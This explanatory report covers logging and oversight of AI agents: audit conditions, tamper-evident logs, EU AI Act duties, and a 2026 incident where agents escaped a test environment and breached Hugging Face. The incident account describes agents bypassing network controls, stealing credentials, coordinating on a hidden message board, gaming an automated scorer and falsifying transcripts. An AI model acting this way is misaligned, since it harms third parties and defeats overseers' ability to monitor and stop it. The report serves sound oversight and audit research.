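A daily review may be enough for an agent that only reorganises files, but the reviewer can work only with what the log contains. The same is true of a company that wants to learn from a failure, find out who was responsible or restore what an agent changed. Many logs omit information these tasks need, and some can be altered without anyone noticing.

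### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. To reach a verdict, an auditor has to establish what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke a policy, who was responsible, and how far anyone can trust the evidence. Each of these questions gives rise to a condition:

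- Recoverable actions: the record includes every action that matters to a policy, in enough detail to reconstruct it. The subscription company's log might have an entry for all forty emails and still fail this condition. If each entry gave only the tool and the time, the company could not tell which twenty-eight customers to write to.
- Coverage of the whole run: the record includes blocked attempts, retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Suppose a check blocked the agent's first draft, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the new version. If the log contains only the search and the final email, the auditor cannot tell an ordinary run from a successful attempt to get round the check.
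- Decidable policies: a program can work out from the record whether the agent complied with each policy.
- Attributable responsibility: the record links the action, through every tool and agent involved, to the person who started the task.
- Intact evidence: nobody can alter the record without leaving a trace.

An organisation needs all five conditions, because a record can fail any one of them while meeting the others. Nian and colleagues define ten measures across the five conditions and call a run auditable if seven specific measures meet thresholds that the organisation chooses. They give no guidance on choosing these thresholds. The other three measures, such as the delay in detecting a violation, describe only the audit's quality and cost.

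### One missing field

Suppose the company in their example has a policy that a person must approve any email containing customer data before the agent sends it. The log of the run looks like this:

| Time | Action | Data involved | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Search customer records | Customer data | Not recorded |
| 10:03 | Query outside service | None | Not recorded |
| 10:05 | Send email | Customer data | Not recorded |

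The agent complied with the policy if someone approved the email at 10:04 and violated it otherwise, but the log would look the same in both cases. Nian and colleagues therefore allow a policy check to return "undecidable" as well as "comply" or "violate". If F(π) is the set of fields that policy π requires, and F(L) is the set that the relevant entries in log L preserve, a program can decide whether the agent complied only if F(π) ⊆ F(L). Here F(π) includes the approval and F(L) does not, so storing more entries of this kind would not make the policy decidable.

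The researchers say this is not a deep result, but it means a company has to decide before the agent runs which policies it will want to check. Later analysis cannot restore a field that nobody recorded. A missing field can also hurt people who did nothing wrong, since an employee who refused to approve the email could not prove it.

An auditor also has to be able to tell an action that nobody approved from one whose approval record is missing. Tallam proposes that each record carry the identifiers of related records. If the entry for an email refers to approval 17 and the log contains no approval 17, the auditor at least knows that a record is missing.

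Existing recordings of agents often lack approvals and timestamps. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from three public test collections through a program that checks rules about the order and timing of events. Five general rules flagged about 70% of the attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so a rule that depended on earlier events could do little more than flag risky types of action. A company's own logs may be better, because the people who made these collections had no particular reason to record approvals.

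Even a recorded approval may not explain a failure. A program checking the subscription company's log would find the employee's approval and report that the agent had complied. To understand the leak, the company would also need a record of what the employee saw.

A log of tool calls can also miss what happens between the calls. When an agent works for a long time, the surrounding software often replaces older text with a summary, which can omit an instruction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. If a summary dropped the instruction "attach only the last invoice" and the agent then attached the wrong file, a log of tool calls would show the attachment but not why the agent chose it.

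Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, compared types of record on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault. A log of only the tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults. A fuller record, which also tracked information into summaries, memory and other agents, revealed 98.3% and raised no false alarms. It also identified the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs. The comparison favours the fuller record, because the researchers planted the kinds of fault they had designed it to reveal. Still, it shows that a log can list every tool call and miss most faults of those kinds.

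### Hash chains and signatures

A complete log is of little use in a dispute if someone could have rewritten it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

| Level | Protection | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change an entry undetected |
| 1 | Append-only | The storage system does not let anyone delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the links after it |
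| 3 | Signed | An outsider can verify the log without relying on the system that produced it |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash. A toy version can use small numbers: multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last two digits. Three entries from the subscription company's log would give:

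| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The search returns 40 customers | 7 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| 2. The employee opens 1 email and approves the mailing | 7 × 40 + 1 = 281 | 81 |
| 3. The agent sends 40 emails | 7 × 81 + 40 = 607 | 07 |

If someone later changes the second entry to claim that the employee opened all 40 emails, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 40 + 40 = 320. The last two digits, 20, do not match the stored 81. If the forger replaces 81 with 20, the third entry no longer matches, because 7 × 20 + 40 = 180, which gives 80 instead of 07. Deleting the second entry also causes a mismatch, since the third entry's hash would then be 20. With two-digit hashes, a forger could easily find a different entry that gave the same result. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

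The chain does not reveal every kind of tampering. A forger who can rewrite the whole log can change the second entry and recalculate everything after it. The new hashes, 40, 20 and 80, are consistent, so only someone who had kept a copy of the original 07 would notice. Removing the last entry also leaves a valid chain, which ends at 81.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded, because it only detects later changes to the log. If the software had failed to log the approval, the chain would have had two entries, with the hashes 40 and 20, and both would have passed the check. An entry that was false when the software wrote it would also pass.

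Digital signatures make some changes to a log detectable. The logging software signs entries with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Someone who can edit the stored log but does not have the secret key cannot sign the altered version. The company itself usually has the key, however, so a customer or regulator who distrusts the company needs a further safeguard. Signing an old log also does not show whether it was changed before it was signed.

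One remedy is to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that groups events into batches and publishes a 32-byte code for each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The events stay private. In a test with artificial data, the system cost $2.30 per 100,000 events in batches of 100. If each tool call produced one event, a coding session of 540 calls would cost just over one cent. The company could still rewrite events before publishing the code for their batch, so shorter intervals give better protection.

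### Where to keep the log

An agent that can edit files can also edit a log stored among them. Shah and Kathrotia argue that the software surrounding the model should write the log entries, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They also argue that this software should store the entries where the agent cannot modify them. The company could send each entry to a separate system through an account that can add entries but not change them, and give the agent no credentials for that system.

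The log should also be kept separate because an agent's work can be undone. Software that returns an agent to an earlier point may also delete the session history after that point. If that history is the only log, undoing a harmful action also deletes the evidence of it. Records of approvals need the same protection. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which an agent that retried or resumed a task could use one approval several times, unless the system separately counted how often the approval had been used.

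Keeping the log in a separate store protects it from the agent but not from an administrator who can rewrite the store, a case that Shah and Kathrotia exclude from their design. They also leave two problems open. An attacker could steer the agent towards a channel that nobody logs, or bury the important entries under a flood of others. A script's actions can also go unrecorded by accident, if the log shows only that the script ran.

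A detailed log is also a risk. If the subscription company's log stored every attachment in full, it would contain another twenty-eight copies of the leaked payment histories. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping hashes and labels in the log and the full text in a separate store that is encrypted or open to few people. Twenty-eight identical hashes would show that twenty-eight customers received the same file without revealing its contents. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand take up about half a megabyte. The log of an agent that works from screenshots needs far more space, because an auditor may need the original images.

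### How common usable records are

Nian and colleagues scanned six prominent open-source agent projects with Agent Audit, a program they wrote to find weaknesses in source code without running it. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept the model's output without checking it. The researchers argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

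That is plausible, but the scan did not test whether any project logs approvals or protects its log. The number of real weaknesses may also be well below 617, since only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence category. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with a later version of the program, it classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of these concerned powers that OpenClaw's developers had deliberately given to extensions.

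In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording and tracing what agents do, and found few reports of records protected against tampering. They chose the works by following citations from fifteen starting points, so they may have missed some. Commercial systems may also have protections that their owners do not publish.

If the log is missing, an investigator can sometimes recover part of it from what the agents wrote. Nian and colleagues tested a method that slightly changes how each agent chooses its words, leaving a statistical pattern that an auditor with the right key can detect. When four to six agents worked together on a text, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent from the finished text alone. In a harder test with all the agents' identifiers removed, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly, compared with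 0% to 4% for other methods.

The method works only if the company installed it before the failure. It identifies only who wrote the text, so it might show which agent drafted the disclosed email but not whether a person approved it. Nian and colleagues accept that it cannot check policies or repair altered records, and they do not regard it as a substitute for good logging. They also acknowledge that all their evidence comes from tools they built themselves, and that they have not carried out a complete audit of a working system.

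### Reading the record

A program can check whether an approval came before an email, but many policies are harder to express as rules. Nian and colleagues give the example of a policy that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. Someone usually has to read the record to judge whether the agent complied.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes how difficult this can be. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists set agents ordinary research tasks and then examined the results and logs. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent's results fell within the permitted range, and the scientists at first believed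 it had succeeded.

When the researchers reviewed how the agent had reached its answer, they found that it had used data from a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The answer would have passed a check of the output, and the agent might have used the same shortcut on a less typical fly.

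The scientists could discover this from the record because they had set the task and knew the correct method. Other errors were harder to see. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0, and others number it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbering can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code runs without an error, and the resulting graph looks plausible.

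The record may also be too long to read easily. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. They exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. The record of a single run may also be scattered across plans, tool calls and memory. Even with the full record, users often could not tell why an agent had chosen a tool or relaxed a constraint. Asking the agent for an explanation is a poor solution, because the explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

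Programs also have trouble identifying which step caused a failure. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the best of three early methods was right only 14.2% of the time on one set of failures by groups of agents. Later methods have done better.

Passi and Singh recommend giving people a few informative cues instead of everything. Ryo's cue was a simple graph of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines did not rise and fall in turn, he knew something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. For the subscription company, a useful cue would be the number of customers named in each attachment. A reviewer would see twelve ones followed by a forty and not need to read the rest of the log. But someone has to think of the cue first, as with a rule.

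The fieldwork covers only one laboratory and does not measure how often reviewers miss errors. It probably understates how hard review is for most companies, since these scientists examined agents' work as part of their research. A security analyst usually has less time and knows less about the task.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and AI built into certain regulated products. The Act would probably cover an agent that screened job applications, but not the subscription company's agent.

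Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation (activeMind.legal, *Article 12*). The Act prescribes specific fields only for certain biometric identification systems. For other systems, Article 12 does not require a record of approvals, a hash chain or a signature.

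In the text adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 gives the same duty to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also monitor the system, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

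*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share the work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which such a log does not capture. The employee who approved forty emails after opening one is an example. This is the paper's interpretation, not a ruling by a court or regulator.

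Article 14 also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. The Act therefore does not treat logging as a substitute for being able to stop a system.

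None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all four articles. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some systems already in use may remain exempt for longer under a grace period in the Act, which the Omnibus also clarified, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

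When Article 14 applies, a company could comply by providing a stop button that a person operates. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button helps only if the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. Article 14 sets no time limit for the decision to stop the agent and does not require software to make it.

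## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about alerts and stopping

In the summer of 2026, staff at OpenAI had to decide several times whether to stop agents that were breaking their restrictions. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software, and some of the agents escaped their isolated environment. They took over parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives the times of many of the agents' actions and of the staff's responses, so outsiders can compare what the company's software detected with what people did about it.

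The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could download software packages from an internal server, and most of the trouble passed through that server. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it applies to customers' agents to measure the models' full abilities.

### Warnings before the intrusion

On 12 May, an agent in training lacked a file it needed and left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into an unauthorised message board. By 26 May, agents were using the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not report that anyone stopped the training as a result.

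On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package server. The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

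This alert did most of what an alert can do. It came within 28 hours of the agents gaining administrator rights, and the people who received it investigated and correctly identified the cause. The staff still let the run continue, and OpenAI does not explain why. Signs of an attack may have looked to them like part of the test, since ExploitGym asks agents to attack software.

The agents continued for another week. Late on 4 July, their activity overloaded the package server and it stopped working. A second alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and software that the agents had installed. They took the server offline that day, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The agents had held administrator rights for about nine days and lost them only after they had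 crashed a server that other people needed.

OpenAI also blocked the weakness the agents had used and reported it to the server's developer. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. But the responders to the first alert had found the board eight days before the second alert, and another team had seen it in May.

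The repair closed one route out of the test environment. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. By 00:06 on 8 July, at most about a day after the tests resumed, agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness. Later that day, agents set up a new message board. OpenAI notes that these agents came from a model trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI had rebuilt the server without retraining the model. After its 2011 loss, Knight Capital had likewise fixed only the system that had failed.

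### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Three outside researchers examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Two work for METR, which tests AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the new board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

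On 9 July, OpenAI's controls denied one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found a way around them. It is useful for an agent to keep trying after a refusal if it looks for a permitted route, as Progent's design intends, but dangerous if it keeps looking for a forbidden one. If a refusal doesn't stop the run, it should at least produce an alert, but OpenAI lists no alerts at the company between 5 and 19 July.

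The agents obtained confidential data from one of Hugging Face's computers at 04:38 on Saturday, 11 July, and ran their first command there at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's machines.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection with discovering the attack. A language model sorted through the company's security signals, and several of them together revealed the intrusion. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a technology company's blog post summarizing Hugging Face's later timeline, several security tools produced signals during the attack that were given too low a priority, and nobody connected them in time. Both accounts can be true if the signals were connected only after the agents had spread. Hugging Face has since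 changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts had not reliably reached responders that quickly at weekends.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes an attacker that rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. The attacker's last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access and almost 58 hours after the first confirmed disclosure of data.

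The victim therefore ended the intrusion before the company running the agents knew about it. Activity had already fallen the day before, but this is not evidence of a successful response either. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data had been affected.

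OpenAI's agents were still running. Some had regained administrator rights over the company's package server on 13 July, and on 19 July agents used a new weakness to move further into its research systems. At 12:03, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

In the five hours and 34 minutes between the alert and the response, the agents did the following:

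- At 14:43, they stole access tokens and used other credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool.
- At 15:59, they took control of a machine that ran the package server.
- At 16:48, they created a new administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.
- At 17:34, one of them completed its assigned challenge, three minutes before anyone began to stop the runs.

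A pause within an hour of the alert would have come 1 hour and 40 minutes before the first of these. But staff would have needed to know which runs to pause. The alert concerned accounts on a server that many agents used, and responders linked it to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is now building tools to halt runs across the company by type of workload, agent or test, which suggests its responders had no quick way to do so in July.

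In the first hours of 20 July, after the runs had been stopped, responders disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs that day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

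Some of the agents on 19 July came from a different unreleased model and had not taken part in the earlier attack, but they found helpful keys and code that previous agents had left on the server. Removing what an agent leaves behind is therefore part of stopping later agents.

### Detection delay and response delay

The delays in these events had different causes. In the table, detection delay starts at the first clear sign in OpenAI's published timeline, and response delay ends at the first step that restricted the agents.

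| Activity | Who or what noticed | Detection delay | Response delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board, from 12 May | An internal team, around 26 May | About 14 days | About 40 days |
| Administrator rights, from 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool, on 27 June | Under 28 hours | About 8 days |
| Renewed administrator rights, from 13 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool, on 19 July | About 6 days | 5 hours 34 minutes |
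| Hugging Face intrusion, from 11 July | Hugging Face's detection system | Not published | Not published; under 58 hours for both delays together |

Two of the alerts in the table were triggered by something other than the activity listed beside them. The tool flagged probing on 27 June and unusual account activity on 19 July, and both times people found the wider problem by investigating. The delays would be different if measured from the action that triggered each alert.

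Faster detection would have helped most in July, when agents had administrator rights for six days before an alert led to action. It would have changed little in June, because staff received a timely alert and decided to do nothing. Under Schwartau's timing condition, the days lost to that decision count as response delay, as do minutes spent reading an alert.

All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a weekend. The 19 July alert came at about 5 a.m. on Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is based. Three alerts are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI does not say whether staffing affected its response. But agents work at the same speed on weekends, when the people who supervise them are usually slower to respond.

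### What investigators recovered from the logs

The records were much more useful after the attack. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It recovered them from logs on an outside computer that the agents had used as a base. The company was lucky that the attacker didn't delete those logs. Otherwise it would have had only its own logs to rely on.

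The number of actions made the attack hard to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed and led nowhere, so an analyst watching them one by one would have seen the successful steps scattered among many failures. According to noze, almost 7,700 of the actions took place on 11 July alone, or more than five a minute. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, similarly describes how much evidence such agents leave for defenders to interpret.

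Hugging Face used language models to read the log, and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters rejected requests that contained real attack commands, so it switched to a model it ran on its own machines. According to noze, a simple search of the log found only a quarter of the stolen credentials because the agents had encoded much of their data. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding.

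The company could then replace the stolen credentials, rebuild the affected machines and check whether anyone had altered its public models and software. It found no sign of tampering. The logs therefore helped the company recover, but they could not undo the agents' copying of private data.

Hugging Face's records alone did not identify the operator. The link to OpenAI emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and it replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI's server name also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered its responsibility. Neither company could assign responsibility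 until they compared records, which they did because OpenAI was trying to clean up what it thought was a separate incident.

OpenAI's investigators also traced the first file that an agent wrote to the package server back to 20 April, three weeks before the first message. They reviewed records of past training and found that, during one of the training runs that produced the main model, it had begun to probe systems outside the task more often and had sometimes been rewarded for it. This is the incident's strongest support for reading logs afterwards, because the review found a cause that blocking the agents' network connections would not have removed.

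The record of the agents' reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. After reading the agents' messages and reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly looking for clues to how the automated scorer worked, since many already had a way to produce the required answer and were trying to make it look legitimate. A company that accepted Hugging Face's explanation might protect the answer files and leave the scorer as it was.

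### Gaps and false entries in the record

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which the researchers had to reconstruct. They also sampled 100 messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

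Agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts (about 7%) to mislead the automated scorer, making a tool call appear to return a result it had not returned. Every case the researchers found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out better-hidden falsifications. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors read. The two findings are compatible only if those logs differ from the transcripts the researchers received, and neither report makes clear whether they do.

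There is similar uncertainty about the message board. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, the day after agents gained control of the machines that stored them. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed many messages, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check. Copying each message to a separate system as it arrived, as Shah and Kathrotia recommend for agents' logs, would have avoided this doubt.

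The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. The agents made several errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. The researchers' account is independent of OpenAI's staff, but the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them.

### Whether the newer monitoring would have prevented the breach

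OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. Its monitor for internal coding agents, which Tarre described in March, had focused on coding and mostly left out research tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and obtained data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, more than 76 hours later. Even a slow monitor could have raised an alert a day before the breach.

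It also seems likely that the monitor would have detected something. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had found the board, and many described it openly in their reasoning. A monitor with an independent 10% chance of flagging each of 50 agents would miss all of them with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chances would not really be independent, because a monitor that missed the board's significance in one transcript might miss it in the others. Even so, the number of agents would have made detection much easier than with a single agent acting alone.

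But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. It does not say which activity would have triggered the page, or how many other pages the monitor would have sent during the same days. OpenAI says hindsight helped it improve its retrospective reviews of training. If hindsight also shaped the deployed monitor, catching this incident would be weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next one.

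The larger difficulty is that paging staff does not stop an agent. The alert of 27 June came about two weeks before the breach, far more warning than the new monitor would have given. Staff investigated it, found the message board and let the run continue. To prevent the breach, staff paged on 8 or 9 July would have had to stop every run involved and keep those runs stopped for longer than they did after the outage.

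They would have had better reasons to do so, because a page on 8 July would have shown that the repairs completed two days earlier had failed. The staff on 27 June had no such failure to consider. The activity on 27 June was real, so OpenAI's later rule for the most serious alerts would probably have required a pause even then, if the monitor had rated the alert serious enough. The claim is therefore fairly strong evidence that OpenAI could now detect a similar attack early, but weak evidence that its staff would stop one.

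### OpenAI's tests of its other safeguards

OpenAI also tested safeguards that it uses in its products but had not used in these evaluations. One is a second model that reviews an agent's riskier tool calls before they run and can block them or ask the user. OpenAI applied this reviewer to records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This supports checking actions in advance more directly than the claim about paging does, because the reviewer could have held an action without waiting for the security team.

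OpenAI calls the experiment preliminary and does not report the number of runs or the false alarm rate. A replay also cannot show what an agent would have done after a refusal. These agents had spent days looking for ways around their restrictions, so some would probably have tried again with actions that the reviewer did not flag.

In another test, OpenAI gave models ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software that its products use. In some cases, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. If the same factor had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have joined. The real number could have been lower, because most of the 700 joined after other agents had posted instructions and credentials on a board, which a small group might never have built. But one agent found the credentials that hundreds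 of others could then use.

These results suggest that OpenAI's customers face a lower risk than its researchers did in July. The results do not apply to tests that need the safeguards switched off, where the company has to depend on isolation, monitoring and its ability to stop the run.

### The limits of a few published cases

The events at OpenAI all involved the same package server and kind of test, and each failure made the next one easier. The four delays are therefore closer to one case than to four independent observations. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an unauthorised attack, so nobody can yet say how typical its course was.

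Public cases also exclude most successes. If a company's alerts led staff to stop 99 agents within minutes but failed to stop one, which then broke into another organisation, the public would probably hear only about that one and might conclude that alerts never work. Many respondents to the Enterprise Management Associates survey reported catching an agent in time, but companies have little reason to publish minute-by-minute accounts. Public cases may also exclude some failures. Hugging Face noticed its attacker and announced the attack, but an organisation with poor logs might never learn that an agent had been inside its systems.

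No one can know what would have happened if staff had stopped the run on 27 June. The agents would have lost their administrator rights about a week earlier, and the server might not have failed. But OpenAI would still have had a model trained to be highly persistent, and might have restarted the tests after the same narrow repair. The breach could then have happened in early July instead of on 11 July.

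Independent review could settle some of this, but the only one so far did not cover the decisions that matter most here. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to examine the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation and the intrusion of 19 July. Only OpenAI has therefore given an account of why nobody stopped the agents in June, and it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals. The Decoder reports that METR has argued that a full investigation should also establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned remedies address the causes, and that this could take weeks or months.

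## How often anomaly detection is right

All three alerts that OpenAI described concerned real problems. The people who receive an alert do not know in advance whether it is real, and how seriously they take it probably depends on how often earlier alerts were false. Anomaly detectors are prone to false alarms because they look for unusual behaviour, and most unusual behaviour is harmless.

### What detectors compare

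A detector can examine an agent's tool calls, how much data the agent moves and where, the model's written reasoning, and how well the agent's actions fit the user's request. The table shows what each check would reveal about the subscription company's mailing.

| Evidence | What the detector compares it with | How the faulty emails would look |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of tool calls | Sequences in earlier runs | Normal, since every mailing is a search followed by emails |
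| Volume of data | The usual size of attachments | Unusual from the thirteenth email onwards |
| Destination | Addresses and services the company trusts | Normal, since every recipient is a customer on the list |
| Stated reasoning | Plans the user would be likely to reject | Unusual only if the model writes about attaching the search file |
| User's request | What the user asked for or allowed | Unusual if the detector can see what the file contains |

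Knowing the destination would not help here, but it matters a great deal for coding agents, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on who can read what is stored there. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code now checks whether a code upload's destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs.

A detector can judge a run against the user's request without any history. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Listing and deleting jobs are ordinary actions, so a reviewer could see the problem only by asking whether the user had meant that job. Anthropic also tried a version of its reviewer that saw the tool calls but not the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it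 blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

### Unusual and harmful behaviour

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes two ways of finding intruders in a computer system. Signature detection looks for patterns that people have already identified as harmful. Anomaly detection does not depend on known patterns, so it can notice new attacks and misuse of legitimate access that is hard to describe in a rule. The subscription company had no rule about the search file, so it would have needed anomaly detection.

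But an anomaly detector can flag a harmless action, such as emailing an unusually long invoice, and miss a harmful one that is common. If nobody noticed January's leak, the detector would learn from January's records that most reminders carry a very large file, so February's leak would look normal. Axelsson warned that an attacker could deliberately train a detector this way.

Anomaly detection works best when normal behaviour is repetitive. An ordinary program tends to make the same requests to the operating system in the same order every time it does a job. Axelsson describes an experiment in which researchers recorded short sequences of these requests from nine Unix programs. Detectors learned the normal sequences from part of the record, and the best detectors raised very few false alarms on the rest.

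Agents do the same job in different ways. One run might search for lapsed subscriptions by date, while the next exports the whole customer table and filters it with a script. A ten-step task with three acceptable ways to do each step would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, acceptable sequences. Records of 1,000 runs would cover fewer than 2% of them. Some sequences would be much more common than others, but many harmless runs would still be new to the detector.

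The company could compare a coarser measure, such as the number of emails per run, but the detector would then miss harm that does not change that number. The baseline also shifts whenever the developer changes the model, the tools or the system prompt. An agent that finds a permitted way around a failed search can produce much the same unusual sequence of actions as one that is evading a restriction.

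### The base-rate problem

Axelsson's main argument is that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a company makes N runs, of which a share b, the base rate, are harmful. The detector flags a share d of the harmful runs (its detection rate) and a share f of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate). It then raises N × b × d true alerts and N × (1 − b) × f false ones, so:

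precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

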